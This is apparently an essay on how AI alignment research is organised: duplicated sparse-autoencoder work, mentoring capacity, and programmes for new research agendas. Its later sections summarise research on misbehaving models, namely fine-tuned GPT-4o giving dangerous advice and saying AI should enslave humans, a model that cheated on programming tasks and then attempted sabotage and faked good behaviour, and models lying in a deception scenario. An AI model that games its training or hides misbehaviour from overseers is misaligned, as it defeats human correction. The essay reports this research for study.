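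The small group depended heavily on larger teams' published work. Anthropic researchers had investigated the idea that models represent more features than they have neurons, and OpenAI had published an automated way to score how interpretable a feature is. The group also built on an earlier project by its member Lee Sharkey, and acknowledged that a 2021 paper had used a similar method on language models. It then released its code. So both teams built on earlier work, even though they made the discovery at nearly the same time, and the small group might not have started its project if the companies had kept their earlier work private.

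### What happened after the two papers

Other researchers took up the method quickly. In late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe listed 11 follow-up papers and projects, some of them from Google DeepMind. They say Anthropic's results inspired this work, which suggests the established team attracted more of the attention. But the small group's paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites both teams.

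Then, in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a more practical test. The team trained probes to recognise harmful requests from users, some using the model's raw internal activity and others using features from a sparse autoencoder. The raw-activity probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar types of request, where the sparse autoencoder probes did noticeably worse. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, Transformer reported that DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work more generally.

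DeepMind's test didn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful, because it started with a concept the researchers already knew they wanted to detect. *Position* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts instead, and they could be good at that without being the best detectors of harmful requests. Some researchers turned to using simple tools on concrete safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model, an approach described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

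Many others continued to work on sparse autoencoders. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research listed 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and closely related methods. Only attempts to make models misbehave had more, with 57, while debate had six. These counts depend on how the compilers divided up the field, and they tend to be higher for topics that are easy to write papers about. Some of the 44 also came out before DeepMind's results. Even so, a large part of interpretability research was on one method about two years after it became popular.

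### Was the duplication wasted?

When a second team independently gets the same result as the first, other researchers have more reason to trust it. As an invented example, suppose researchers initially give a new method a 30% chance of working as described, and a team reports success 80% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One success raises the chance that the method works to 63%, a second, independent success raises it to 87%, and a third raises it to 96%. Further successes can add little, so the first repetition usually increases confidence much more than the fifth.

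The second success adds no evidence if both teams would make the same mistake. The two 2023 papers used different models, so their shared result is less likely to be a peculiarity of one model. But both teams judged their features mainly by interpretability. Their agreement was therefore good evidence that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features, but weak evidence that those features would help make AI safer. DeepMind tested one safety use of such features about 18 months later.

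So the original duplication was probably worthwhile. If there was waste, it more likely came from the many groups that refined the method before anyone had established what it was good for.

Biology provides larger-scale evidence that independent repetition is valuable. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug or chemical affects a particular gene, and compared them with the results of a separate programme of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims from several papers held up 45% more often, though that figure could be anywhere from 22% to 74%.

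One study of drug experiments looked at 2,493 claims that each had at least two published findings. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than claims from separate teams with more varied methods. This is the strongest evidence for scattered work, because it shows that such work can be more reliable as well as more varied. However, drug experiments are easier to check than most alignment claims, and the study didn't assign scientists to either kind of community.

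A field with many small groups isn't necessarily decentralised in this sense. According to a 2025 paper quoted in Transformer, most claims about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, came from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community. New groups that all use their mentors' methods would provide less independent confirmation than you would expect from their number.

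### Too many papers to absorb

A field can also become so large that good new work gets lost in it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, its citations became more concentrated on papers that were already widely cited, and its list of most-cited papers changed less. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

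Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on the papers that everyone knows, so a new idea can't slowly build a following. They also found that new papers in large fields were less disruptive, but they measured disruption with the index that Huang and Xie later criticised. Their citation findings don't depend on that index.

Alignment is far smaller than the fields where these effects were strongest. But fewer than 100,000 papers may be enough to overwhelm a field with so few experienced readers. If half of the 2,000 or more fellows due to finish training programmes in 2026 each wrote one paper, they would produce more papers than Arb Research listed for the whole field in 2025. An established team can deal with some of this by having a lead decide what its members should read. A funder who backs many new agendas gives researchers more to read, and should probably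 take that reading time into account when deciding what to fund.

### How to tell whether alignment work accumulates

The most useful measure would be how often unconnected groups use a paper's results, tools or datasets in their own research. Someone could randomly sample papers from small groups and established teams, wait two or three years, and count how many had been used this way. Counting citations would be easier but less informative, because authors often cite papers that didn't affect their work. Measuring reuse in another part of machine learning would show whether alignment is unusual. Work that companies never publish should be counted separately where possible, since leaving it out would make established teams look better than they are.

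Researchers could measure duplication by looking for pairs of papers that report the same result within a year of each other, then checking whether later papers compare the two. If they do, the field has gained a replication, but if later papers cite one or the other and never both, the repetition has mostly been wasted.

Arb Research's Graveyard would be a good starting point for studying abandoned agendas. For each one, somebody could check whether there is a public explanation of why it ended, with enough detail for a newcomer to learn what would have to change to make the idea worth trying again. Funders could do this more thoroughly because they also know about projects that ended before anyone listed them.

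Private vocabularies need a different test. Researchers from one group could read a description of another group's result, with the names removed, then try to identify the closest earlier work and say whether the result conflicts with their own findings. If experienced researchers regularly failed, that would be a worse sign than a large number of new terms.

It would also help to know how quickly researchers respond to bad news about a method they use. After a result like DeepMind's, one could ask them whether they had heard about the result, and whether they had changed their plans or had a reason not to.

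## Where does a mentor's time do the most good?

A newcomer to alignment can read everything published about a method and still choose a bad project. Papers mostly describe work that produced results, and authors seldom list the ideas they rejected or explain how they knew when to give up. People usually learn to make these judgments by working with a research lead.

In the 2023 memo, Kidd argued that a good mentor and a group of peers are the best way to turn someone into a lead. The mentor gives quick feedback, steers the trainee away from predictable mistakes and knows a lot that is hard to learn any other way. Suppose a trainee builds a probe that seems to detect when a model is lying. An experienced mentor might ask whether the lies in the test data are longer than the true statements, and the trainee could find out in an afternoon that the probe is only measuring length. Without that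 question, the trainee might spend three months on follow-up experiments.

Choosing a good problem is harder to teach. After its 2025 interviews with employers and funders, MATS called "research taste" perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive. Someone with research taste can pick promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Trainees can practise this by proposing a project, hearing a lead's objections and trying again, but that takes much more of the lead's time than assigning a project.

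Trainees may also pick up their mentor's mistakes. Kidd advises them to "download, but don't defer", which means learning the mentor's way of thinking well enough to use it and then looking for its faults. In 2023 MATS asked fellows to write a plan after a month, explaining which danger their project addressed and how the research would reduce it. Several fellows had switched mentors when their interests changed. MATS also mixed fellows with different mentors in housing and discussion groups so they would hear other views.

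Peers can do part of a mentor's job. Kidd recommends an exercise in which one person proposes a plan and another tries to break it. This takes none of the mentor's time, but a group of newcomers is less likely to recognise a dead end that none of them has seen before.

### How many people can one lead supervise?

Mentoring capacity is the number of junior researchers that the available leads can supervise well. It is small because a lead has to understand each project before giving useful advice on it. Suppose a lead has ten hours a week for supervision and needs one hour per trainee to keep up with their work. With four trainees, the lead has six hours left for advice, or 90 minutes each, but with eight, only two hours are left, or 15 minutes each.

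Established teams are also limited by mentors' time, which is why Kidd warns that they lose focus when they grow too large for their research managers to handle. Joining an established team therefore helps someone learn to lead only if somebody there has time to mentor them.

Suppose the field has 100 leads with four trainees each, and 10% of the trainees become leads within a year. The field gains 40 leads (100 × 4 × 0.10). If each lead takes on eight trainees instead and the conversion rate falls to 5%, the field trains 400 more people but still gains only 40 leads, although some of the additional trainees may become good research contributors. Doubling the number of trainees produces more leads only if the conversion rate falls by less than half.

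The harm from poor mentoring can compound because trainees go on to become mentors. At 40% growth a year, 100 leads become 538 after five years. If overstretched mentors produce leads who are slightly worse at mentoring, and the conversion rate is 8% instead of 10%, there are only 401. These totals illustrate the effect but are much too high for a real field, since the model assumes that nobody leaves and that every new lead can supervise four people straight away.

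Someone other than the lead can do some of a mentor's work. MATS employs research managers who help fellows plan, solve practical problems and communicate with their mentors. Fellows estimate that this help lets them get 18% more done on average. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, points out that a manager with six fellows would then add about as much work as one more fellow. Filan considers it plausible, but not obvious, that the figures can be taken at face value. They are self-reported, and they don't measure whether fellows are working on the right question. Still, if a manager handles the scheduling, the lead can spend the whole meeting on the research.

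The choice of trainee also matters. If supervision would raise one person's chance of becoming a lead from 40% to 45%, and another's from 5% to 15%, the lead's time is better spent on the second, unless the first would be a far better lead. MATS heard in 2025 that employers short of supervisors prefer people like the first. Choosing them gets more research done at each organisation, but the field's best mentors then spend little time on the people who would gain the most.

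### Do students do better in small groups?

The best evidence on how many people a mentor should take comes from academic science. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) used mentorship records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They defined the size of a student's group as the number of people the same mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation. Groups in the top quarter by size for that year were "big", and those in the bottom quarter were "small".

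Xing and colleagues counted a student as having "survived" in academia if the student went on to train at least one person within 25 years. This is close to becoming a lead in the growth model. Among people who graduated in the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for those from big groups. The gap remained when they compared students with similar early publication records and similar mentors. Students of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to survive.

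Xing and colleagues suspect that busy mentors have too little time for each student. In big groups, the students who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups, there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because the mentor had time for everyone.

But the survivors from big groups trained more people themselves and received more citations than the survivors from small ones. Big groups may have taught them more, or may have driven out everyone except the strongest. In chemistry and physics, people from small groups were more likely to train at least a few students, while people from big groups were more likely to train more than five.

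This is a reason for a student who wants to stay in research to choose a small group, but not necessarily a reason for a field to prefer small groups. A mentor with twice as many students would still train 30% more future mentors even if their survival rate were 35% lower. In the growth model, 100 leads with eight trainees each and a conversion rate of 6.5% would add 52 leads a year instead of 40. Alignment has many more willing trainees than mentors, so the number of leads each mentor produces may matter more than the number of trainees who drop out.

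This calculation could easily mislead, though. Universities have a limited number of permanent posts, and survival rates fell in all three subjects after the 1970s as the number of students kept rising. If every mentor doubled their group, survival rates might fall much further than the difference between groups suggests. The database also records only formal mentors, and it counts as a dropout someone who does excellent research for a company but never trains a student.

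A big group in this study also differs from a big organisation, because Xing and colleagues counted students per mentor. By this measure, an alignment team with six leads and 20 junior researchers would have small groups, while a single lead with 15 fellows would have a big one. When the study appeared in a journal, the Copenhagen research group behind it, NERDS (2025), described itself as fairly big but with several mentors who weren't too busy. The study therefore gives little support to independent projects with no mentor, and more to established teams that add leads as they add people.

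### What do people gain from an exceptional mentor?

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied the training records of nearly 40,000 scientists. They compared students whose mentors later won major prizes with students whose mentors had similar records but did not win. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win a prize, be elected to America's National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

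Everyone in this comparison had a mentor, usually a good one, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone. It does show how much more an outstanding mentor may add than a good one, which is a reason to put the most promising trainees with the best leads. But a prizewinner's students may also benefit from the mentor's reputation and contacts, which wouldn't make an alignment agenda more likely to be correct.

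Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they worked on topics of their own and wrote no more than a small share of their papers with their mentor. Xing and colleagues found that writing papers with a mentor was associated with later success, but they counted papers from the training period, whereas Ma and colleagues looked at whole careers. The two results are consistent if people do best by working closely with a mentor at first and then choosing their own direction. Neither study can show that leaving a mentor's topic causes success, since able researchers are probably more likely to have a better idea of their own.

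A second mentor may help with that step. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under one mentor as graduate students and another afterwards. The later mentor mattered more to their success, and people did better when they combined ideas from both. An alignment researcher could likewise work under a second lead with different assumptions before starting an agenda. That would also reduce the risk that new agendas all inherit the same blind spot.

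Mentoring is only one way an eminent researcher helps other people. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured what happened to co-authors when 112 leading life scientists died suddenly. The study followed 5,267 pairs of stars and co-authors, and matched each bereaved co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator was still alive. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

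The co-authors were faculty members with careers of their own, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the result does not measure mentorship. The fall was no larger for the star's former trainees, but it was larger for people who worked on similar topics, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas more than any help with funding or contacts. Being in the same place as the star mattered less. Independent alignment researchers who can already run a project may therefore get much of this benefit by collaborating with a lead elsewhere. Trainees may need closer contact. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, that mentors pass on unwritten knowledge best face to face.

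A dominant figure can also discourage people from trying something different. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the star's field, while people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. Some of them may have stayed away before then because they expected the star and the star's allies to reject their ideas. If so, a trainee who joins the field's leading team gains a better source of ideas but may find it harder to pursue an idea the team dislikes.

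### Leave now or stay two years?

Suppose a promising trainee could leave today to start a research agenda, with a 20% chance of being a capable lead. Two more years in an established team would raise that chance to 40%, but the team might never let the trainee lead. We can compare the two paths by the expected years of capable leadership each would give the field before it is too late for the work to help.

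| Years in which the work can still help | Leaves now | Stays, with a 75% chance of room to lead | Stays, with a 50% chance of room to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

If the chance of getting room to lead is 75%, staying is better when the work has more than six years to pay off. At 50%, staying is never better, because the lost opportunities cancel out all the person's gains from training. These chances are invented, but the choice depends on how much people learn in two years, how soon powerful AI arrives, and what teams do with people who outgrow their jobs.

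Staying looks better if the trainee also mentors others. Suppose in the second year they supervise two newcomers who would otherwise have had no supervisor, and raise each one's chance of becoming a lead by five percentage points. In the five-year case, this adds about 0.2 years of leadership, even if a quarter of the new leads never get the chance to lead either, which makes staying slightly better than leaving. The benefit disappears if another lead would have supervised the newcomers anyway.

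Being denied room to lead also matters less if people then leave. Someone who stayed two years and then always found a way to lead, inside the team or outside it, would provide 1.2 expected years in the five-year case and 3.2 in the ten-year case, more than if they had left at once. But a good salary and familiar colleagues may keep them in the team as contributors. An employer could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start when the person may propose an agenda, and a funder could offer them a grant if the employer says no.

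But people who start early may learn to lead by doing it. If two years of independent work taught as much as two years in a team, leaving would always be better in this model. Kidd takes roughly this view of founding organisations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, disagreed in the comments on Kidd's late 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*. Nanda generally recommends gaining experience in the field before founding something, because founders constantly face hard decisions, have no mentor to consult, and often get no clear sign when they choose wrongly. Nanda struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder.

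Kidd replied that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. Nanda learned on the job, but in a programme that already had staff and other mentors. Kidd also agreed that strong researchers should lead new research organisations, and argued that less experienced people could start other kinds, such as advocacy groups. On research, then, they disagree mainly about how often beginners can learn, without supervision, the skills a founder needs.

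### Does rapid growth lower the standard?

Training more people could reduce the quality of mentoring for everyone. Kidd's 2025 post mentions an influential but unnamed 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field. Oliver Habryka made a similar argument in *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (2022). Habryka runs Lightcone, which operates LessWrong, and wrote the piece for a private conference on alignment and effective altruism, a movement that has provided much of the field's money and staff.

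Habryka feared that newcomers would arrive far faster than existing members could teach them, and that some would devote themselves to learning what grantmakers wanted to hear. The field could then become a "market for lemons", like a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay full price and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a grantmaker who can't tell sincere researchers from skilled applicants will trust both less. Habryka called these ideas vague and only tentatively concluded that the growth wasn't worth it.

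One reader of Habryka's memo added that newcomers learn from the people already there, so their progress depends on the ratio of experienced people to newcomers. If a community grows too fast, average knowledge falls and may never recover. Another reader asked why the average mattered if the total was higher. The average matters if weak researchers also take up leads' time, fill the forums with poor work or teach the next newcomers badly, but it matters little if they only produce less.

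Kidd admitted to not really understanding the worry that growth will dilute the field. Later programmes and grantmakers can keep high standards however many people enter at the start, and forums can hide poor posts. Most able people don't yet work on AI safety, so growth need not lower average ability. Even if it does, Kidd expects the field to achieve more overall.

Whether later selection can keep the quality of admitted applicants from falling depends on who the extra applicants are. Suppose a programme's test passes 80% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones. With 100 strong applicants out of 1,000, it passes 80 strong people and 45 weak ones, enough to fill 125 places. Then a publicity campaign triples the number of applicants but adds only 50 strong ones. Now 120 strong and about 142 weak applicants pass. If the programme can't rank them and still has 125 places, it will admit about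 57 strong people, down from 80. But if the new applicants are as good as the old ones, the proportion of strong people stays the same and the programme can be more selective. Kidd's reply works if outreach attracts good people or if selectors can make their tests more accurate as numbers grow.

More accurate tests take time, and the people best able to judge research taste are the leads the field is short of, as another commenter on Kidd's post pointed out. The commenter added that good candidates are easier to miss among many applicants. People also need capable peers before they reach a selective programme, so if local groups fill up with people who aren't serious, the programme may have fewer good applicants to choose from.

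Habryka and Kidd also disagreed about whether the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over the last few cohorts, which Habryka thought was obvious. Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate, but Habryka answered that a rush of applicants trying to look good would lower that rate too. Kidd's better evidence was that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had consistently risen. Habryka suspected that the ratings had improved because newer mentors mainly wanted skill in machine learning. Kidd basically agreed and considered it a good thing.

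So they were partly measuring different qualities. MATS may well have become better at selecting people who can run experiments and worse at selecting those who think hard about why AI might be dangerous. Kidd acknowledged that a smaller share of fellows seemed inclined to start new research directions, but believed that the number of such fellows had grown with the programme. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered more very impressive people in the fourth, but also more very incompetent ones. If the field wants more research leads, it should care more about the number of impressive people than about the average, provided the others don't take up too much of their mentors' time.

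Mentors who ask only for quick results may also get fewer future leads. One commenter thought most projects at a recent MATS poster session looked shallow, and observed that fellows' careers gain most from work that others can easily evaluate. The commenter spent three months as an intern in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety and produced only some blog posts, but believed the experience led to deeper work later. As a mentor, they have since chosen fellows who seemed happy to do the same. A funder who judged those fellows by their papers after three months would probably conclude that the mentoring had been a waste of time.

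## What have attempts to create new independent agendas produced?

Few programmes have tried to produce new research directions instead of placing people in existing ones. The most deliberate attempt was Refine, which Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran from August to October 2022. Refine's director, Adam Shimi, wanted researchers with agendas radically different from everyone else's. By his count a few weeks after the programme ended, none of the five participants had such an agenda.

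### Refine's five participants

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that the field needed many more people working on alignment from different angles, because no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem. But according to Shimi, almost every programme relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions about the problem. Many potential researchers also thought, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to master the entire literature, advanced mathematics or machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback.

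Refine tried to give participants feedback without the assumptions of established research agendas. Shimi served as a generalist mentor who looked for merits and flaws in any approach, which also saved research leads time. Participants spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and how people gain knowledge about alignment, then ten weeks developing their own ideas. They discussed each idea's assumptions and limits with Shimi. They continued with an idea if it seemed worth extending, and otherwise wrote up what they had and started another. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the programme, including stipends, travel and housing.

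Shimi required applicants above all to be "relentlessly resourceful", then looked for unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. Two of the five already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

By the end of Conjecture's Refine program, two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, though not radically different ones. A third was still developing one, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 on the original target.

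Shimi was still pleased with much of Refine. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, although others were critical. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

Shimi blamed the design for the failure. Conjecture had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, so the applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi thought the selection should have been stricter about whether people could generate their own ideas, change their minds and cope with the hardships of independent research. The programme should also, in Shimi's view, have started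 with a survey of existing work and a lot of practice at finding flaws in it, because participants spent too long working out what the problem was.

Shimi concluded that newcomers needed more exposure to the existing field early on, though not necessarily a mentor from it. This conflicts with the theory behind Refine, which was partly that newcomers needed less exposure to other people's views.

Shimi also came to doubt the aim of creating new researchers with new agendas, because it left the hardest question, what somebody has to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi's own team at Conjecture was working on that question, and running Refine took time away from it. Leaving it to others might have made sense if there were decades to spare, or if Shimi had no ideas about it. Conjecture didn't plan a second cohort.

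### What can five people show?

If each Refine participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. At 20%, all five would fail about a third of the time. The result is good evidence only against very high success rates. At 45%, five failures would happen only 5% of the time. To rule out a 10% rate with the same confidence, Refine would have needed 29 failures in a row, or about six cohorts. To rule out a 2% rate, which supporters of long shots might accept, it would have needed 149, or about thirty cohorts.

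The five were also not independent trials, because they were recruited through the same advertisements, had the same mentor and followed the same timetable. A mistake in any of these could have affected all of them. Refine tested only one version of the programme, and only once. A few weeks after a three-month programme is also very early to judge whether somebody will found a new line of research.

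At least three of the participants later helped to start or run something in the field. By May 2023, Tamsin Leake had founded a nonprofit called Orthogonal. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that it worked mainly on QACI, an attempt to define mathematically a goal that a superintelligent system could safely pursue. This is probably the closest any of them came to Refine's target. But Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of the risk, so the agenda didn't start from entirely new assumptions. In 2024, Linda Linsefors was recruiting project leads for AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects.

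Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, the small group that later merged into Resolution. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. His role there doesn't show that Refine created a new agenda, because he was responsible for strategy and outreach. The research director was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and the executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had trained at MATS. Refine may still have helped Timaeus by keeping a capable person in the field.

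Timaeus has also gone further than most small groups, but its leaders are still not satisfied. When they and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute launched Resolution, they wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies train their most advanced models. They had a reason to stress this, since they were arguing for a new large organisation, but the criticism also applied to their own work.

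### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta's project failed for more ordinary reasons. Mehta finished a MATS fellowship in autumn 2024, went through an incubator for new safety organisations and co-founded Coordinal Research, which set out to automate safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and AI agents would write the code, run it and send back a report with a record of what they had done. The founders expected AI to speed up all research soon, and thought it would be good if safety research benefited first.

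Mehta and a co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, spent much of early 2025 applying for grants without success. That spring, an investor who had previously turned them down agreed to invest, and they raised $125,000. More than half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. They split in October. Mehta started again with another co-founder in November, and they split in late January 2026.

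Meanwhile, AI companies were building the same tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, overtook an early version of Coordinal's system and later gained features much like another tool Mehta had written. Mehta concluded that outsiders will struggle to add much with this kind of work, because the companies will build most of it anyway, and faster.

In early 2026 Mehta made a last attempt to show that the idea worked. The system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving was interested enough to ask for a budget, and Mehta proposed $1 million for a year to cover three engineers, some contractors, a part-time manager and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing a lack of research experience.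 By then newer AI models matched or beat the system's RE-Bench results.

Mehta concludes that a grant too small for the work "may be net-negative", because it keeps people trying without giving them enough to succeed. The field then loses much more than the grant. Mehta estimated that the work would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates, so 18 months of it would be worth about ten times what the investor put in. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the capable person's time that Coordinal used up was worth more than the investment.

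Whether a small grant is enough or becomes a trap can depend on what the agenda needs. Timaeus started with only slightly more money than Coordinal raised, but Murfet had a university salary, and much of the theory needed little computing. Coordinal needed engineers, cloud servers and a finished product.

More money might not have saved Coordinal either. Mehta admits trying to do three people's jobs, building mainly for personal use, and showing the work to almost nobody. Mehta also thinks the RE-Bench experiments should have come six to ten months earlier, which an experienced research lead might have insisted on. The $125,000 would have paid for those experiments several times over, so at least part of the problem was how the founders used their money.

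### Programmes that ask for less

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, put even less pressure on people to produce anything than Refine had. Its organisers believed that alignment still lacks the basic concepts it needs, and that short programmes push newcomers to accept someone else's framing because they can't get results in a few months any other way. They invited 30 people and told them not to attempt empirical work or anything they could make much progress on in a month.

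At first the participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, so the organisers told them directly that the aim was to look in the right kind of direction. The organisers also relied less on mentors than most programmes do. Participants used an app to say which topics they could explain, then taught each other, usually at a whiteboard. Some participants planned careers in policy or public communication rather than research, which the organisers first saw as a flaw and later as a benefit.

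A month afterwards, participants rated their willingness to recommend AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They valued the month, but Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic about their programme, and Refine's director still scored it 0 out of 5. AFFINE's organisers put little weight on the ratings. It will take years to find out whether any of the 30 participants starts a good agenda, and by then they will have done many other things that could explain it.

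The PIBBSS fellowship sought variety by bringing researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Shimi thought its group was more diverse than Refine's, though PIBBSS also had trouble recruiting from the social sciences. When its organisers reviewed their first summer, they chose to discuss how the programme had gone and left out the fellows' research findings.

AE Studio, an American software company, pays for research on what it calls neglected approaches. In one such project, in 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models so that their internal activity was more alike when they processed statements about themselves and about others. They hoped that a model which represents others much as it represents itself would be less inclined to deceive them. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to lie about where something valuable was, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%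 for a small model and from 100% to 2.7% for the largest one. The idea is new and the first test is encouraging, but lying about which room an object is in is very different from deceiving the people who train the model. AE Studio also has a business to support its researchers, which most small independent projects don't.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment*, which Betley, Tan and colleagues published in February 2025, is the best recent example of a small group changing what large ones work on. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving people dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected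 to bring this out, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

They then tried to find out why. Training on secure code had no such effect. More surprisingly, training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

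The group came to this line of research by accident, while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. It noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave alarming answers about itself. Even an original research plan written a year earlier would probably not have included the experiment.

The paper had eight authors. The senior author, Owain Evans, leads Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, and the others came from several universities, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They didn't need a company's computing power, because OpenAI sells further training of GPT-4o as a service. They also repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They adapted their training examples from a dataset Anthropic researchers had made for a different study.

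The group was small and independent of the AI companies, but it was experienced and had ties to them. Evans had been publishing research on truthfulness in language models since 2021, and the group worked with Anthropic's fellows on subliminal learning. By late 2025 it had offices in Berkeley and, according to Evans, recruited through a six-month fellowship from which it expected to hire some people permanently. By the definitions used in this debate, it falls somewhere between a small bet and a small established team.

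The large laboratories followed quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a feature they called a "toxic persona" that strongly controlled the behaviour. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could undo most of the damage. Finding the cause suited sparse autoencoders better than Google DeepMind's test had, because nobody knew in advance what to look for.

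In November, Anthropic researchers reported a similar result in conditions closer to how the company trains its own models. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to attempt sabotage and fake good behaviour. When researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This matches the security class result in the original experiment, but in a form that a company could use.

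A small team could find the effect, but only people at OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals, and only a company could test the effect in its own training process. This closely resembles the division between explorers and extractors that did best in Thoma's simulations. The division worked here because the companies were watching and the result was easy to check, since another team could repeat the basic experiment in days. A new theory of what makes an agent safe would be much harder for anyone to pick up.

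The case is good evidence that a few people with an experienced lead can still find something that much larger teams missed, but weak evidence for funding newcomers without such a lead. Like Karnofsky's historical examples, it can't show how often such successes happen. The discovery is also about how models go wrong, and it is still unclear how much it will help align far more capable ones.

### Does independence bring variety?

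Much of the case for small independent projects assumes that researchers who are free to choose will pursue different agendas. John Wentworth, who had agreed to judge some of Refine's output, thinks the way the field selects researchers makes this less likely. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

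Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors could be fooled. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she has made no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate and has small but tangible results in the same time. He feels encouraged and funders can see that he has produced something, so he stays. In this way, the field can fill up with people working on easy problems even if nobody prefers easy problems.

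The effect can be very fast. As an invented example, suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. After six months, 5% of those on hard problems have results, compared with 60% of those on easy ones, and funders renew only the people with results. On average, that leaves 2.5 people on hard problems and 30 on easy ones, so the share on hard problems has dropped from 50% to 8%. After a second round at the same rates, it is below 1%. A field could lose almost all of its variety this way within a year, even if every grant went to an independent researcher.

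Wentworth adds that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it, then find a reason why an easier one matters. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who are more likely to see how to start on a hard problem, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field. He thinks the selection problem also affects large organisations, because a company that wants to build powerful AI quickly will favour safety researchers whose views are compatible with doing so.

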